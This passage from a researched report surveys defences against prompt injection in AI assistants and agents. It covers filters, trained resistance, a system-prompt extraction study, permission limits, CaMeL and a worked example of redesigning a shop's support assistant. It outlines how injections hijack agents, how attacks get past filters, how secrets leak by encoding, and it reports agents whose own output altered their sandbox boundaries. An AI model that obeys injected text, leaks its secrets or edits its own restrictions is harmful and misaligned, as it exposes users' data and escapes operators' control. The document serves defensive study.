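A company can reduce the risk by controlling how its assistant handles untrusted text. Some measures make the model less likely to follow an injected instruction. Others limit what the application can do if the model follows one anyway.

### Training models to resist injections

Developers train models to resist prompt injection by giving them tasks that contain injected instructions and rewarding them for ignoring those instructions and finishing the user's task. A company gets this protection by choosing a well-trained model, usually with little loss of usefulness. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on simulated banking, workplace chat and travel tasks. With no added defence, its attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, but up to 58.6% of the time against the older GPT-4o-mini.

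Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoDeL* that models trained on a fixed set of obvious injections learn what those injections look like, then fail when a malicious request fits into a plausible workflow and takes effect several turns later. CoDeL therefore trains the model against a second program that keeps searching for injections that still work. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports average attack success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models across six adaptive attacks.

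Earlier defences also reported low attack success rates. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes how Milad Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each of twelve published defences, most of which had claimed near-zero attack success. Most of the twelve then failed more than 90% of the time. The new training methods may do better, but their results are provisional until outsiders have tried as hard to break them.

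### Marking and filtering untrusted text

Developers can also put tags or special characters around outside content and tell the model to treat it only as material to work on. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting. A simpler method repeats the user's request next to the outside content as a reminder. Both methods add little overhead, but neither strictly separates instructions from outside content.

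A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks outside content first and removes anything resembling an injection. Ma and colleagues tested several filters with a fixed attack and then with attacks that an LLM had rewritten for each target in six rounds, knowing only which ones had succeeded. These are the results for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, one of the newer models in the study:

| Defence | Tasks completed when not under attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of rewritten attacks |
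|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Spotlighting | 75.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| Reminder | 89.5% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 45.6% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 91.2% | 2.3% | 14.7% |

A real attacker could use either fixed or rewritten attacks, so the higher of the two rates is the better guide. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but it also removed harmless text that the agent needed, and the agent completed only about half as many tasks. The reminder did better than PIGuard against rewritten attacks, without this drawback. But about 40% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini still got past the reminder, so it isn't dependable.

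Filters did worst when the user told the agent to follow instructions in outside content, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, rewritten attacks succeeded in 54% of these cases, compared with 17% when the user had specified the whole task. The 54% figure comes from only 24 cases, but the other filters showed the same pattern on that model. If the agent is supposed to follow instructions in a document, a filter has little basis for telling legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

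David C warns developers against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can always reword their prompts. He also advises them to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

### The April 2026 evaluation

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested how long defences last. They put three invented secrets, such as an access token, in a chatbot's system message. An automated attacker tried to extract them by direct injection, sending ten messages per round and using the replies to improve them. Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters turned off.

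The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 1. Each secret it revealed added 0.3, and the chatbot's name and phrases from its instructions added less. They counted a score of 0.9 as a critical leak and stopped each test there or after 500 rounds.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Full leak by round 9 |
| Input filter (fixed patterns and an LLM) | Critical leak at round 39 |
| Security rules in the system message | Critical leak at round 49 |
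| Tags around the user's text | Critical leak at round 84 |
| Developer's instructions ranked above the user's | Critical leak at round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the system message | Critical leak at round 277 |
| Output filter | No leak detected in 500 rounds |
| All of these defences together | No leak detected in 500 rounds |
| All except the output filter | Worst score 0.1 in 500 rounds |

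The output filter was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing pieces of the system message. The abstract reports zero leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs it describes, at 5,000 attacks each, would total 30,000. The 15,000 may refer to each of the two configurations that included the filter.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact matches. If the model had encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, both would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Most of them work for Swept AI, a testing company whose product the paper recommends.

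They also write that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. But in 5,000 attacks on the combination without an output filter, the score never exceeded 0.1, so the model never revealed a complete secret. Combining weak defences can apparently give fairly strong protection, at least against this attacker.

The chatbot had no tools, so the study can't show whether any of these defences would stop an agent from deleting files or forwarding mail. An output filter has to be given the text to look for, and a harmful tool call may contain no secret. The paper's advice to keep secrets out of prompts and its warning about short tests are more widely useful. With security rules at both ends of the system message, the worst score was 0.05 after 25 rounds and 0.95 by round 277.

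### Narrow permissions and separate credentials

Any of these defences can fail, so developers also need limits that still work when an injection succeeds. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports advice from Amazon's cloud business and the training organisation SANS. Both regard instructions in a prompt as suggestions and "default-deny" as the actual control. Under default-deny, an agent can use only what somebody has expressly allowed.

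Progent, a research system, uses ordinary code to check every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. It derives these rules from the user's request. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small open model. Averaged over three runs, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They describe this as a single small test and did not try the strongest kinds of attack.

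Progent's rules interfere more with some kinds of work than with others. In the *AutoDojo* tests, Progent lowered the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 66.7% to 63.2%. On a second set of more open-ended tasks, such as shopping and managing code repositories, the share fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. An agent that works out what to do as it goes soon needs a tool that the rules weren't written to allow.

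Read-only database access is a simpler limit, though it leaves private records readable. Developers should set the limit in the database account itself. If the software between the model and the database enforces it instead, a flaw in that software can defeat it, as happened with Anthropic's reference server.

Giving each agent its own credentials stops an attacker who injects instructions into one agent from using another's access. Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor quoted by Poireault, also recommends credentials that expire quickly. Both measures are familiar and fairly cheap, yet most of the breached organisations in IBM's study lacked access controls on their AI.

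Fogel said that lists of permitted commands made some attacks easier, because the agent already had approval for the commands the attacker needed. In other attacks, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. A permission should therefore cover a command's inputs as well as its name, and the agent should not be able to edit its own restrictions.

### Outbound channels and human approval

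Limiting how data can leave an application can prevent theft even after an injection succeeds. The developer can restrict which sites an agent may contact, remove links from its answers and stop the chat window from loading outside images. Microsoft did much of this in Copilot, but researchers repeatedly sent data out through approved Microsoft services. An agent may also need to send data out as part of its ordinary work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injection can put sensitive data in a plausible message.

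Human approval covers some of the remaining cases. The application asks the user to confirm a risky action before taking it. This works best when requests are rare and show exactly what the application will do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) expect that checking an email will take little effort on a computer screen but be much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful reader could miss data hidden in invisible characters.

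The main objection is that people approve requests by habit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn about tired or overloaded reviewers, and Supabase tells its users to expect fatigue and to be wary of the option to always approve. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, cites Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. These are good reasons for concern, but none of the three measured how often people approve an agent's harmful actions.

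### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A more ambitious design keeps outside text from reaching the model that chooses the actions. Willison proposed a version of this, the dual-model pattern, in April 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the outside content. The quarantined model stores its results under labels, and the privileged model can have other software display or send a labelled item without seeing its contents.

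Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

Their system, CaMeL (2025), closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. As Willison describes it, the process has four steps:

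1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, without seeing any outside content.
2. A special interpreter runs the program, calling tools and the quarantined model as needed.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. An address taken from an email remains untrusted, and so does anything derived from it.
4. Before a risky call, such as sending mail, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. It can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

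These tags are a modern form of the capabilities that Hardy wanted for the compiler at Tymshare. The protection comes from ordinary code, so it doesn't depend on recognising an injection.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in its developers' tests, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used about 2.8 times as much text. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion far more with smaller models. It held attack success to 1.8% or less on all five of these models, but DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed only 38.6% of its tasks, down from 89.5%. The developers' tests used o3, a stronger reasoning model, which may have been better at writing the programs that CaMeL runs.

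The benefit also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted most of these attacks, so CaMeL lowered their success rate only from 1.8% to 0.5%, while task completion fell from 70.2% to 40.4%. A company might accept that loss for an assistant that makes payments, because an attacker who finds better wording still has to get past CaMeL's policy.

CaMeL doesn't stop every injection. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the email can still influence what the summary says. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and CaMeL's developers concede that frequent requests for approval could tire users. They also showed that some information can leak through side channels, which are indirect signs such as whether a step ran. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that CaMeL's restricted version of Python still has features that make strong guarantees difficult.

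Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs of this general kind, including simpler ones. In one, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In another, it commits to a plan before reading any outside content. If a user asks such an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan fixes the recipient, so an injection in the calendar could change the text of the message but not who receives it.

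### A support assistant, redesigned

This invented example draws on Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case studies of a database agent and a customer-service chatbot. A furniture shop's assistant answers customers' support tickets and summarises them for staff. It has one database login with full rights and can email anyone, and its answers can include images loaded from the web. An attacker who files a ticket might get it to reveal other customers' details, delete orders or issue a refund.

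| Change | Harm removed | Harm remaining | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make the database login read-only | Deleted or altered records | Customers can obtain other people's details in a reply | The assistant can't file returns or issue refunds |
| 2. For each ticket, allow access only to that customer's records | Theft of other customers' details through a reply | Staff summaries still need access to all tickets | Answers that draw on other customers' cases |
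| 3. Give staff a separate assistant and login, with no access to addresses or payment details | Theft of those details through the staff assistant | An injection can still send out the text of other tickets | Staff must look up personal details themselves |
| 4. Block web requests and outside images, and allow email only to the customer's address on file | Sending ticket text to an outsider | False answers and misleading summaries | The assistant can't write to couriers or suppliers |
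| 5. Restore returns and refunds as fixed functions, with staff approval above £50 | None, since this step restores a service | Unwanted returns, small wrongful refunds, and large ones approved by habit | Staff time |
| 6. Have a quarantined model read each ticket and return only an order number and a category from a fixed list | Tickets that make the assistant take extra steps | A wrong category, or the wrong one of the customer's own orders | Unusual requests go to staff |

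The second change does the most for customers' privacy, because a customer who manipulates the assistant then sees only what their own account page would show. It follows a rule David C relays, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The database must take the customer's identity from the login session. If the model supplies it, an attacker can claim to be someone else, as Pedro and colleagues did on their job site.

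The third change addresses the problem in the Supabase demonstration, where a customer's ticket caused an employee's agent to access private tables. Supabase now goes further and advises developers to connect agents only to test copies or anonymised records, never to live data. Developers can follow that advice while building an application, but a support assistant needs access to real orders.

None of the six changes prevents a false answer. An injection could still make a staff summary leave out an urgent complaint, and the model could make the same mistake without an attacker. The fifth change deliberately brings back some risk, because an assistant that can't arrange a return may not be worth running. The shop can limit the loss by capping each customer's total refunds in ordinary code.

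### Layers, and the case against tight limits

Large vendors combine both kinds of measure. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google protects its Gemini assistant in products such as Gmail and Docs. Fixed rules require user confirmation for some actions, clean up web addresses and restrict which tools the assistant can use in sequence. Google can change these rules quickly when it learns of a new attack. It also uses classifiers and LLM-based checks, and trains Gemini itself to ignore injected instructions.

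Google keeps these defences current by collecting attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generating variants, and running simulated attacks with and without each defence. Gavish says that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. The EchoLeak researchers got past Copilot's several layers one by one.

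Gavish writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", and OWASP's 2026 list is based on the same view. As the security company Mend.io summarises it in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), developers should assume the model will be fooled and build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. Most of the tools needed for this are old, such as limited permissions, spending caps and human approval for irreversible actions. Companies also need to know which agents they have, and many companies do not know this.

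Monitoring can limit the damage from attacks that get through. David C recommends logging tool calls and investigating failed ones, because an attacker will probably need several tries. Fogel says monitoring has to work as fast as the agents do, since an attack can unfold in minutes.

The strongest objection to tight limits is that they remove much of what makes agents useful. David C cites one proposal, apparently the rule about dropping privileges, whose author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record. Strict policies can also give people more exceptions to approve, which makes them more likely to approve out of habit.

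For general-purpose assistants the objection is largely right, as Progent's results on open-ended tasks show. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the trade-off. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and suggest building agents for narrower jobs. The shop's assistant loses little, because its developers know in advance what customers usually want. Someone who wants an agent to read every email and do whatever each one asks can't have the same protection, because that agent has to follow instructions from strangers.

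### Official guidance and legal duties

Government advice mostly favours limiting what agents can access and which tasks they are given. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. TechInformed reports that the guidance tells organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to begin with low-risk tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) describes suitable work for agents as repetitive, well defined and low-risk.

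In October 2026 CISA, the NSA and the US standards agency NIST followed this with ten voluntary practices for handling incidents involving rogue agents, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). David C's recommendations for Britain, which are also guidance and not law, follow ETSI TS 104 223, a European technical standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems.

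The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, but its reporting duty applies to manufacturers and doesn't cover how much access a company should give an assistant it uses.
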